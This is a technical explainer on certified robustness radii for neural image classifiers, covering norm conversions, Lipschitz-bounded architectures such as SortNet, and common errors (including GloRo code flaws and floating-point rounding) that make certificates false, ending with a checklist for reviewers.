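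Wong and colleagues say the formula overestimates by a constant factor. The exact volume formula for a ball gives a radius of about 1.36 for MNIST and 53.7/255 for CIFAR-10. In 784 dimensions, using 1.58 instead of 1.36 makes the ball's volume roughly 10⁵⁰ times that of the cube.

The two guarantees would not be interchangeable even if the volumes matched exactly. Dividing ε₂ by √d gives ε∞/√π, so on MNIST an L2 certificate at 1.58 implies an L-infinity radius of 0.056, not 0.1. In the other direction, an L-infinity certificate at 0.1 implies an L2 radius of only 0.1. The method that introduced these two benchmarks also performed much worse on the L2 one. On MNIST, the best L-infinity result at 0.1 left 3.1% of test images misclassified or uncertified, while the best single network at an L2 radius of 1.58 left about 55%.

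Wong and colleagues add that any two MNIST digits are at least 3.24 apart in L2 distance, so 1.58 is about half the minimum. If two images with different labels are 3.24 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and have an L2 radius above 1.62 at both. Certifying the larger L-infinity benchmark for MNIST, 0.3, by conversion would require an L2 radius of 8.4. Networks designed for the L-infinity norm have been certified at 0.3 on more than 93% of the test images, and it is hard to see how any L2 certificate could do the same.

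### How much of the factor √d is real

A smaller L-infinity radius is not necessarily a weaker guarantee than a larger L2 radius, because a cube is much larger than a ball of the same radius. Converting an L2 radius r to an L-infinity radius of r/√d understates the network's L-infinity robustness only if its true L-infinity radius is larger than r/√d.

Let L^(2) and L^(∞) be the smallest Lipschitz constants of F_c − F_j for L2 and L-infinity changes to the input. They are the largest L2 norm and the largest L1 norm that the gradient of F_c − F_j reaches. The inequalities for changes have a counterpart for constants:

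L^(2) ≤ L^(∞) ≤ √d · L^(2).

Converting an L2 radius to an L-infinity radius divides the margin by √d · L^(2), while a direct L-infinity certificate divides it by L^(∞). The radius lost in conversion therefore depends on how evenly the gradient's magnitude is spread across its entries. The table uses gradients with 3,072 entries and an L2 norm of 1.

| Gradient | L1 norm | Factor lost by using √d |
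|---|---|---|
| All entries equal in size | 55.4 | 1 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 44.2 | 1.25 |
| 100 entries equal in size, the rest zero | 10 | 5.5 |
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 55.4 |

Converting an L2 guarantee to L-infinity loses a factor of √(d/k) when the gradient has k nonzero entries of equal size. Converting from L-infinity to L2 is exact when the gradient has one nonzero entry and loses a factor of √d when all entries have the same size.

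The Gaussian row describes a linear classifier with random weights. A standard normal number has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.8, so d such numbers have an L1 norm of about 0.8 · d and an L2 norm of about √d. The true ratio of the two constants is therefore about 0.8 · √d. If this classifier has an L2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, its true L-infinity radius is about 0.81/255, compared with the converted 0.65/255. Most of the drop from 36/255 is a real difference between the two radii, because changing every value by one grey level can move the image by an L2 distance of 55/255.

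The conversion loses even less in the three-class example. Class 3 has a margin of 2, and the difference of rows, (2, −4), has an L1 norm of 6, so the ratio of margin to norm is 2/6 = 0.333. The ratio for class 2 is 1, so the exact L-infinity radius is 0.333. Moving both coordinates by 0.333, to (0.667, 0.333), makes classes 1 and 3 tie. Converting the L2 radius gives 0.447/√2 = 0.316, or 95% of the exact value.

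The binding class can change with the norm, which is another reason to compute L-infinity quotients directly where possible. Suppose one rival class has a margin of 2 and a difference gradient of (2, 0, 0, 0), and another has a margin of 2.2 and a difference gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1). The first class binds in L2, where the quotients are 1 and 1.1, but the second binds in L-infinity, where they are 1 and 0.55.

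The gradients of a deep network vary across inputs, so the loss from conversion has to be measured for each network. Some evidence suggests that the two norms also pose different problems in practice. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, attacked ordinarily trained networks within an L1 ball and within an L-infinity ball, neither of which contained the other. No adversarial example from either attack lay in the other attack's ball.

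Zhang and colleagues cite several proofs that randomized smoothing cannot give useful L-infinity guarantees at radii much larger than the order of 1/√d, so the √d factor reflects a limit of smoothing as well as the conversion from L2.

Leaving out the √d factor makes a certificate false. In *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, Abuduweili and Liu (2024) write the L2 radius as margin/(√2 · L) and the L-infinity radius as margin/(2L), using the same symbol L in both. Each formula is correct if L is the Lipschitz constant for the matching norm. But they estimate L as the largest singular value of the matrix of the logits' gradients, which belongs in the L2 formula. With that L, the conversion gives an L-infinity radius of only margin/(√2 · √d · L). On CIFAR-10, anyone who puts the singular value into the L-infinity formula may report a radius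 39 times too large.

### Combining L1 and L-infinity guarantees

An L-infinity radius alone says little about L2, but adding an L1 radius helps considerably. For a gradient g,

‖g‖₂² = Σ |g_i| · |g_i| ≤ ‖g‖∞ · Σ |g_i| = ‖g‖∞ · ‖g‖₁.

The largest value that ‖g‖∞ reaches is L^(1), the constant for L1 changes to the input, because L1 and L-infinity are dual to each other. Hence

L^(2) ≤ √(L^(1) · L^(∞)).

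Dividing the margin by each side of the inequality shows that the L2 radius is at least the geometric mean of the L1 and L-infinity radii. This also holds with several rival classes, because the overall radius in each norm is the smallest of the rivals' quotients.

In the three-class example, the largest absolute entry of (2, −4) is 4, so the L1 radius is 2/4 = 0.5. The geometric mean of this and the L-infinity radius of 0.333 is 0.408, while the true L2 radius is 0.447.

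Croce and Hein studied a related problem. Suppose we know that the prediction stays the same within an L1 radius ε₁ and within an L-infinity radius ε∞, and that neither region contains the other. If nothing more is known, the nearest point outside both regions has one coordinate equal to ε∞ and shares the remaining ε₁ − ε∞ equally among the others. The guaranteed L2 radius is its distance,

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1)).

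A linear classifier gives a larger radius. Its boundary with any rival is flat, so a boundary that misses both regions also misses every straight line between them. The prediction therefore stays the same throughout their convex hull, the region that all those lines fill. Croce and Hein calculate the largest L2 ball inside it. Let k be the whole part of ε₁/ε∞ and α the fractional part. The radius is then

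ε₁ / √(k + α²).

In the example, ε₁/ε∞ = 1.5, so k = 1, α = 0.5 and the radius is 0.5/√1.25 = 0.447, which is exact.

| Information used | L2 radius in the three-class example |
|---|---|
| L-infinity radius alone | 0.333 |
| L1 radius alone, divided by √2 | 0.354 |
| Both radii, any classifier | 0.373 |
| Geometric mean | 0.408 |
| Convex hull | 0.447 |

In the same notation, the geometric mean is ε₁/√(k + α). It equals the convex-hull radius when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number and is otherwise at most about 10% smaller.

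The advantage of the convex hull grows with the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10, with ε∞ = 1/255 and ε₁ = 55.4/255, the two regions alone guarantee an L2 radius of 1.4/255, while their convex hull guarantees 7.5/255. This factor of 5.3 is the largest that Croce and Hein found for this image size. For MNIST, the largest factor is 3.8.

A ReLU network is linear within any region where no unit switches between zero and a positive output. Croce and Hein therefore apply their formula within the linear region around an input and limit the L1 and L-infinity radii to the input's distance from that region's border. Their training method, MMR-Universal, pushes the region borders and the decision boundaries away from the training images. They describe the resulting networks as the first with nontrivial guarantees in L1, L2 and L-infinity at once.

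With Lipschitz constants that hold everywhere, the convex hull is safe for any network, linear or not. Every point in it can be reached from the input in two steps: t · δ₁, where ‖δ₁‖₁ ≤ ε₁, and (1 − t) · δ∞, where ‖δ∞‖∞ ≤ ε∞. The two steps shrink the lead over class j by at most

t · L^(1) · ε₁ + (1 − t) · L^(∞) · ε∞.

Each radius is at most the margin divided by the matching Lipschitz constant, so this sum is at most t · M_j(x) + (1 − t) · M_j(x) = M_j(x). The logit of class j can therefore equal that of the predicted class only on the boundary of the hull.

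Adversarial training can use the same geometry without providing a certificate. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes that robustness to L1 and L-infinity changes at the usual radii would not by itself guarantee the usual L2 radius of 0.5. It justifies training against only those two kinds of attack by pointing to the larger L2 ball inside the convex hull.

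### Bounding every layer in the L-infinity norm

An L-infinity radius can also be computed without an L2 constant. A weight matrix W can increase the L-infinity norm of a vector by a factor of at most ‖W‖∞, the largest L1 norm among its rows. Multiplying these norms over all layers gives a Lipschitz constant that uses the L-infinity norm for both inputs and logits, and dividing the top logit's margin over the runner-up by twice this constant gives an L-infinity radius.

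The product of the layers' L-infinity norms avoids the √d factor but can still be larger than a converted L2 constant. For example, the matrix with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) preserves L2 lengths, so its spectral norm is 1, but its ‖W‖∞ is 1.41. For three such layers, the L-infinity product is 2.83, whereas the spectral norms multiply to 1 and converting once at the input raises that constant to only √2 ≈ 1.41. Computing both radii and keeping the larger is therefore worthwhile.

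A designer can also force every row of each weight matrix to have an L1 norm of at most 1. If the activations act on each value separately and never increase distances, the network is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm. Zhang and colleagues call this a standard Lipschitz network, and in 2022 they proved that it can't represent some simple functions well.

For every non-constant function of d bits that depends only on how many of the bits are 1, such as logical AND or OR, there is a data set on which no standard Lipschitz network can fit the labels with a certified radius above 1/(2d) at every point. With 784 bits, this limit is about 0.0006, although a different kind of 1-Lipschitz classifier could reach 0.5.

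The proof for OR uses the all-zeros input, whose label is "false", and the d inputs with a single 1, whose label is "true".

1. For each value inside the network, measure how much it differs between the all-zero input and each single-1 input, and add up these d differences in absolute value. At the input layer the total is 1, because each coordinate changes for only one of the d inputs.
2. The weights in a row have absolute values that add up to at most 1, so a weighted sum of such values also has a total of at most 1. Activations can't increase any difference. Each logit therefore has a total of at most 1, and the difference between two logits has a total of at most 2.
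3. For at least one single-1 input, the logit difference therefore changes by at most 2/d. This change has to turn a lead for "false" into a lead for "true", so one of the two margins is at most 1/d. Halving it gives a radius of at most 1/(2d).

Pairwise constants don't help, because they shrink in proportion to the total in step 2. A weighted sum must divide its limited weight among all the bits it needs to detect, but a maximum doesn't have to. The largest of d values never changes by more than ‖δ‖∞, yet it rises from 0 to 1 when any single bit does. Zhang and colleagues show that every standard Lipschitz network, whatever its depth or width, misses this function by at least 1/2 − 1/(2d) at some point in [0, 1]^d. Always answering 1/2 gives a worst-case error of 1/2, so the best possible network improves on it by at most 1/(2d).

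The theorem limits what a product of layer norms can certify, not what ReLU networks can compute. For example, a ReLU network can compute the maximum of two non-negative numbers a and b exactly as a + ReLU(b − a). The maximum has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1, but the network's two layers each have norm 2, so the product is 4. Zhang and colleagues think ordinary networks can probably avoid the limit with more careful bounds, though certification would be slower. They also note that the result doesn't apply to the L2 norm, where networks built from 1-Lipschitz layers do well in experiments.

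### Networks built from distances

A network that avoids the limit already existed in 2021. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons*, replaced the weighted sum in each unit with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

By the triangle inequality, moving x by δ changes the L-infinity distance computed by each unit by at most ‖δ‖∞. The largest change in the layer is therefore also at most ‖δ‖∞, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The whole network thus has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1 without any restriction on its weights. Its final outputs measure how far the input is from each class, so the network uses their negatives as logits. The certified radius is half the margin between the top logit and the runner-up.

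The argument depends on the L-infinity norm. If the units measured Euclidean distance instead, each of the n units could change by the length of δ, so the layer's output could move √n times as far as its input.

A distance unit can output the largest of its inputs. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, setting b and every coordinate of w to −1 does this. The 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves that two layers of such units can represent any function of d bits. The 2021 paper showed that a deeper network of width d + 2 can approximate arbitrarily closely, on a bounded region, any function with an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1.

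GroupSort networks sort values within groups, and in practice they use the MaxMin activation, which sorts pairs. Finding the largest of many values by comparing pairs takes many rounds, so even ten MaxMin layers are too few to approximate the maximum of 784 pixels. Earlier experiments used no more than four layers. On MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.3, a MaxMin network had a certified accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 92.6% for the 2021 distance network.

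The gradient of a distance unit usually has a single nonzero entry, for the coordinate where x and w are farthest apart. By the chain rule, the gradient of each logit with respect to the image also has a single nonzero entry, of size 1. Converting an L2 constant to an L-infinity constant therefore loses the full factor of √d. On CIFAR-10, using only the L2 constants of such a network would give certified L-infinity radii about 55 times smaller than the direct method does.

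The sparse gradients also make training difficult. When Zhang and colleagues trained a distance network directly, fewer than 1% of its parameters changed during a full pass through the training images. They therefore began with an Lp distance with p = 8, which spreads the gradient over more coordinates, and gradually raised p to 1,000 before switching to L-infinity for the last passes. They also had to leave out the rescaling step of batch normalization because it changes the Lipschitz constant.

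One variant of the distance network adds a small conventional network on top. An input change of at most ε moves each output of the distance network by at most ε, so the outputs stay in a box of half-width ε, and we can propagate interval bounds from that box through the remaining layers.

### SortNet

SortNet, the architecture in the 2022 paper, combines sorting and distances. Each unit adds its own bias vector to the inputs, applies an activation, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The k-th largest of several values can't change by more than the largest individual change, so the unit is 1-Lipschitz in the L-infinity norm. If the activation is the absolute value and all the weight goes to the largest result, SortNet becomes the earlier distance network.

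Sorting thousands of values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang and colleagues avoid sorting by giving the i-th largest value the weight (1 − ρ) · ρ^(i−1), where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. During training, each unit randomly keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ and returns the largest one kept. If no value is negative, the average result equals the weighted sum. For example, with ρ = 0.5 and values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the average and the weighted sum are both 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.525.

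Zhang and colleagues compared SortNet with other deterministic methods on CIFAR-10. IBP stands for interval bound propagation, CROWN-IBP combines it with linear bounds, and COLT certifies with a mixed-integer solver. The first column of results shows how accurately the networks trained for 8/255 classify unaltered images.

| Method | Unaltered images | Certified at 8/255 | Certified at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
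| COLT | 51.7% | 27.5% | 60.5% |
| CROWN-IBP | 45.98% | 33.06% | 53.97% |
| IBP, improved training | 48.94% | 34.97% | 52.85% |
| Distance network, 2021 | 56.80% | 33.30% | 50.94% |
| Distance network with a conventional top | 50.80% | 35.42% | 51.05% |
| Distance network, 2022 training | 54.30% | 40.06% | 54.12% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | 56.67% |

At 8/255, better training of the distance network added almost 7 points, and SortNet added another third of a point. SortNet made more difference at 2/255, where it added 2.6 points. COLT was still ahead at that radius, but it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

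At 8/255, a 100-step attack on the SortNet network left 41.50% of the images correctly classified, 1.1 points more than the certified accuracy. A better certifier could therefore add at most 1.1 points on this network, and any larger gain would require a different one.

SortNet certified 98.14% of MNIST images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1 and 93.40% at 0.3. A larger version with conventional layers on top certified 18.18% of Tiny-ImageNet images and 9.54% of 64×64 ImageNet images, both at 1/255.

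Much of the later work on L-infinity certificates has used ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (February 2026) compared recent gains for such networks but left out CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because Lipschitz-based methods had been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. This suggests that SortNet and related methods kept their lead at 8/255 for several years, although the ranking at 2/255 is different.

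The size of that lead is less certain. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned interval-based methods automatically and often got better results than the original papers reported, so some of the IBP figures in the SortNet comparison may be too low. But they also found that recent progress was much smaller than the original papers claimed, especially at larger radii. Their study compares interval-based methods only with one another, so it doesn't settle whether a well-tuned one could overtake SortNet at 8/255. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests a new method at that radius with a seven-layer convolutional network.

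## Errors that make a certified radius false

Overstating the margin or understating the Lipschitz constant makes a certified radius too large, while the opposite errors only make it smaller than necessary. A reviewer can check for both kinds of error by following the data through the computation, starting with the units of the input.

### Input units

Most image classifiers first subtract each colour channel's mean from the pixels and divide by the channel's standard deviation, which is near 0.25 for photographs with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. Subtracting the mean leaves distances between images unchanged, but dividing by 0.25 multiplies them by four. If the layers after this step have Lipschitz constant L, the classifier as a function of pixels has constant 4L.

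Suppose the margin is 2 and the layers give a pairwise constant of 4. The quotient, 0.5, is a distance in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the radius in pixel units is 0.125. Anyone who reports 0.5 as a pixel distance would count this image as certified at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, even though the constant supports only 0.125.

If the channels have different standard deviations, the smallest one determines the factor. For standard deviations of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, the factor is 1/0.24, or about 4.2, in any Lp norm. With pixels from 0 to 255 and a standard deviation of 64, the division shortens distances, so omitting it from the Lipschitz bound makes the radius 64 times too small. Treating preprocessing as the first layer of the network and including its constant in the product corrects both errors.

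When features have no common unit, a radius in standard deviations may be the sensible choice. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies classifiers for HIGGS, a particle-physics data set with 28 features, at an L2 radius of 0.1 and states that the unit is each feature's standard deviation. In the original units, the certified region is an ellipsoid that extends farther along some features than others.

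### Probabilities instead of logits

Dividing a margin between softmax probabilities by a constant for those probabilities gives a valid radius, but a small one. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every Lp norm. If the logits have the whole-map constant L, the probabilities therefore have a constant of at most L/2, and the L2 radius is

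(p_c − p_j) / (√2 · L/2) = √2 · (p_c − p_j) / L,

where p_c and p_j are the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. Their difference cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed √2/L, or 1.41/L. A logit margin of 10 gives 10/(√2 · L), or 7.07/L, which is five times as large.

The proof uses the derivatives of each probability p_i with respect to the logits, which are p_i(1 − p_i) for its own logit and −p_i · p_j for the logit of each other class j. Their absolute values add up to 2p_i(1 − p_i), which is at most 1/2. This bounds both the row sums and the column sums of the Jacobian, and an interpolation inequality extends the bound to every Lp norm. The constant 1/2 cannot be lowered, because softmax comes arbitrarily close to it when two classes share nearly all the probability equally.

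Probabilities never give a larger whole-map radius than logits. The difference between two probabilities is

p_c − p_j = (p_c + p_j) · tanh(M_j / 2) ≤ M_j / 2,

since the hyperbolic tangent of a positive number is smaller than the number itself. Substituting M_j/2 into the formula for the radius gives M_j/(√2 · L), the radius from logits. For the logits 6.0, 4.5 and 1.0, the two leading probabilities are 0.81 and 0.18, and the radius is 0.89/L from probabilities and 1.06/L from logits. The loss is small here but grows quickly with the margin.

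Nair lists nine papers that assume a constant of 1 for softmax, which would lower the cap on the radius to 0.71/L. Another paper gives 1/4, which is below the true constant and would make the radius twice as large as the proof allows. Dividing a logit margin by the probabilities' constant, L/2, also doubles the radius. Some software multiplies the logits by a factor λ before applying softmax. The constant is then λ · L/2, and leaving out a λ above 1 makes the radius λ times too large. Using the logit margin with the logits' own constant avoids all these errors.

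### Spectral norms from below and from above

Power iteration estimates a layer's spectral norm, which is the most its weight matrix W can stretch any vector. It starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and returns ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. This ratio can't exceed the spectral norm, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together. If the starting vector is orthogonal to the direction W stretches most, the iteration may never converge to that direction.

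Small underestimates of the norms compound across layers. If each of eight norms is 5% too low, their product is 34% too low and the radius is 51% too large.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that approaches the spectral norm from above. The method replaces the matrix W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. It then takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and takes the 2ⁿ-th root to undo the squaring. The largest singular value dominates more after each squaring, so the bound tightens quickly, and it is valid at every step.

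The table compares the methods for a matrix with singular values 3 and 2.9. Power iteration starts from a vector with equal components in both directions.

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.950 | 4.173 |
| 1 | 2.954 | 3.510 |
| 3 | 2.960 | 3.087 |
| 6 | 2.970 | 3.0003 |

In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The matrix entries grow so fast that the software has to rescale them at each step, and the result is an upper bound only if the software undoes the rescaling at the end.

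The Frobenius norm of the original matrix is also an upper bound, but a loose one. Murray found that simple formulas of this kind overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Over a whole network, the factor was between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰.

Convolutional layers create two more risks. Delattre and colleagues assume circular padding, in which the image wraps around at its edges, because a Fourier transform then splits the layer's matrix into many small ones. Most networks pad with zeros, so a reviewer should check that the bound covers the padding in use. An older shortcut reshapes the kernel into a small matrix and takes its spectral norm, which Delattre and colleagues call a loose proxy. For one channel and a 3×3 kernel of ones, the shortcut gives 3. With circular padding, this layer turns an image of ones into an image of nines, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 9.

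Leino and colleagues train GloRo with only a few steps of power iteration per update, and they acknowledge that the result may not be an upper bound. Using this estimate in training is harmless if a true bound replaces it afterward. They compute the final bound by running power iteration to convergence, but the method approaches the norm from below, so it still doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

### Three flaws in GloRo's code

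*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three ways to make GloRo's reference implementation issue false certificates.

The first flaw is in power iteration. After each step, the code divides the vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are small, the vector may be shorter than 10⁻⁹, and the division then fails to restore its length to 1, so the estimated norm is too low. In a toy network with a single weight of 10⁻⁵ in its first layer, the code estimated that layer's constant as 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

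To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with no protection against adversarial examples, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constants stayed practically the same, but GloRo's estimates of them became far too small. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58, compared with 62.8% for the best result in the original GloRo paper. An attack found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with the official tool would be misled into thinking it was robust.

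The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it looks for the largest logit among the other classes, it should exclude only the predicted class, but it excludes every class tied for the largest logit. If all logits are equal, no classes remain to compare, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius, although the correct radius is 0. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs with all logits equal to zero and confirmed the flaw on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

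The third flaw comes from limited numerical precision. With weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computed constants round to 0, and the code again certifies every prediction at any radius.

Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers. The flaws probably had little effect on honestly trained networks. On three networks they trained with GloRo, the original code certified only 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points more test images than a certifier with proven bounds. The version of the code they examined has a separate constant for each pair of classes, which helps settle which constant GloRo uses.

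### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks whether code meets a mathematical specification. The proof covers the program itself, so it rules out coding errors such as the mishandled ties.

The program has two stages. The first computes pairwise constants from Gram iteration and the row distances of the last layer, and the verifier confirms that each is a true upper bound. The second checks whether every margin exceeds L_cj · ε, and the verifier confirms that if the check passes, the prediction is stable within ε. All calculations use exact fractions. Where the program has to approximate, it does so in a direction that keeps the certificate valid, for example by rounding square roots up and adding the largest possible truncation error to the norm.

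| Data set | L2 radius | Test images certified | Certified accuracy | Time for the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Once the constants are known, each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds. The certificates are fairly tight on MNIST, where the share of images whose predicted class stayed the same under attack was only 1.72 percentage points higher than the share the program certified.

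The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also assumes that the network computes with real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and the CIFAR-10 network of this type is far less accurate than the best convolutional ones.

### Why rounding breaks the Lipschitz bound

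A computer that keeps three significant digits evaluates (x + 100) − 100 as 0 when x = 0.499, because the sum rounds to 100, and as 1 when x = 0.501, because the sum rounds to 101. The exact function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but this input change of 0.002 changes the computed output by 1. The jump stays the same size as the two inputs approach 0.5 from either side. Murray notes that a network run in floating point is therefore not a Lipschitz function.

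Murray found false certificates from the verified program on all three of its networks, so a loose Lipschitz constant does not guarantee enough room for rounding errors. The search started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then narrowed in on the boundary from both sides. In float32, the usual 32-bit format, it produced 30 false certificates per network, at L2 radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in the 16-bit format and at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the 64-bit format.

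Such radii are far too small to matter in practice, and the certified points were ones the search had moved close to the boundary, not test images. Murray therefore ran a second search at the networks' standard radii, starting from certified test images and looking within the radius for another 8-bit image that the network would classify differently. He found none for the naturally trained networks.

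The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, much like adding and subtracting 100 in the example. The added biases nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, and biases never affect Lipschitz constants, but in float32 they increase the rounding error by about six orders of magnitude. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%.

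| Network with added biases | L2 radius | False certificates found | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

For MNIST, that is 24 of 9,549 certified images. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples. Both images in each pair it found have ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so restricting the input to such images would not remove the problem.

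### Adding a bound on rounding to the check

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and accounts for rounding separately. Let M̂_j(x) be the margin that the computer actually obtains. The prediction is certified at ε if, for every rival class j,

M̂_j(x) − L_cj · ε − (E_x + E_ball) > 0.

Here E_x bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε of x. Both are needed because the proof moves between computed and exact margins twice:

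1. The exact margin at x is at least M̂_j(x) − E_x.
2. At any input within ε of x, the exact margin is lower by at most L_cj · ε.
3. The computed margin at that input is lower than the exact one by at most E_ball.

Suppose the computed margin is 2.0, L_cj is 4 and ε is 0.45. The ordinary check passes by 0.2. The new check also passes with error bounds of 0.05 and 0.06, but it fails with 0.15 and 0.16.

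The program finds the error bounds by going through the network layer by layer, tracking how large the values can become and how far rounding can have moved them. Each layer multiplies the existing error by at most slightly more than its spectral norm and adds new error, which grows with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. The program also checks that no value can exceed the largest number the format can represent.

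An optional second version of the check also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case. The table gives certified accuracy with exact arithmetic and with both versions of the check. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

| Data set | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic | New check | With measurements | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
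| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 2–5 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 4–9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 6–14 ms |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% | 4–14 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 4–8 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 8–16 ms |

Five of the six networks lose at most 3.6 points, or at most 1.2 with measurements. The CIFAR-10 network loses 19 points, or 8.4 with measurements. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with ε. On CIFAR-10 the input is about 207 times as long as ε, compared with 35 times on 62-class EMNIST. The rounding terms on CIFAR-10 are on average slightly larger than the Lipschitz term. The architecture does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than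 1 point.

The new check rejected every false certificate from both searches. On the networks with added biases, it certified nothing at the standard radii. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 64-bit arithmetic it certified the same inputs as the exact check. Large certified networks such as LipNeXt already use low precision, but Murray's analysis doesn't yet cover accelerators that multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits.

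Murray also made the constants faster to compute by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a bound on its rounding error. Computing them for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds instead of tens of hours, and the norms agreed with the exact-fraction results to about ten digits. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

### A checklist for certified radii

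The sizes in the third column are for L2 radii unless the row names another norm.

| Check | Typical error | Effect on the radius | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input units | Leaving out division by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 4 times too large | Count preprocessing as a layer |
| Norm | Using an L2 constant for an L-infinity radius | Up to √d times too large | Use the matching constant or divide by √d |
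| Outputs | Dividing a logit margin by the softmax constant | 2 times too large | Use logits and their own constant |
| Whole-map constant | Leaving out the factor √2 | Up to 1.41 times too large | Divide by √2 · L |
| Rival classes | Testing only the runner-up with pairwise constants | Too large if another class binds | Test every rival |
| Layer norms | Stopping power iteration early | Too large, compounding across layers | Use Gram iteration |
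| Local constants | Certifying beyond the distance R where they hold | Too large | Cap the radius at R |
| Ties | Excluding rivals that share the top logit | Unlimited instead of 0 | Exclude only the predicted class |
| Arithmetic | Ignoring rounding in the network | Usually negligible, but serious with manipulated weights | Subtract the rounding bounds |

The last check is to run a strong attack on each certified input, limited to slightly less than its certified radius, and see whether the prediction changes. The attack should start from raw pixels, because an attack that works on preprocessed inputs and shares the certifier's mistaken units cannot reveal the mistake. Murray limited the attacks to 0.99999 times ε so that rounding would not push a result outside the ball, then verified each distance in exact arithmetic.

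A single successful attack within the certified radius proves that the certificate is false, but a failed attack does not prove that it is true. On Murray's CIFAR-10 network, attacks changed the prediction for 33.4% of the test images at a radius of 0.141, and the exact check certified 46.1%. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

An attack can also fail to reveal a serious error when the correct certificate is loose. For the GloRo network that Leino and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant was about four times the average of the steepest slopes they found near individual test points. If the true distance to the boundary is four times the correct certified radius, someone who forgets that the inputs were divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 will report a radius four times too large, and no attack can refute it.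 The reported radius may be true for that image, but the calculation does not prove it.

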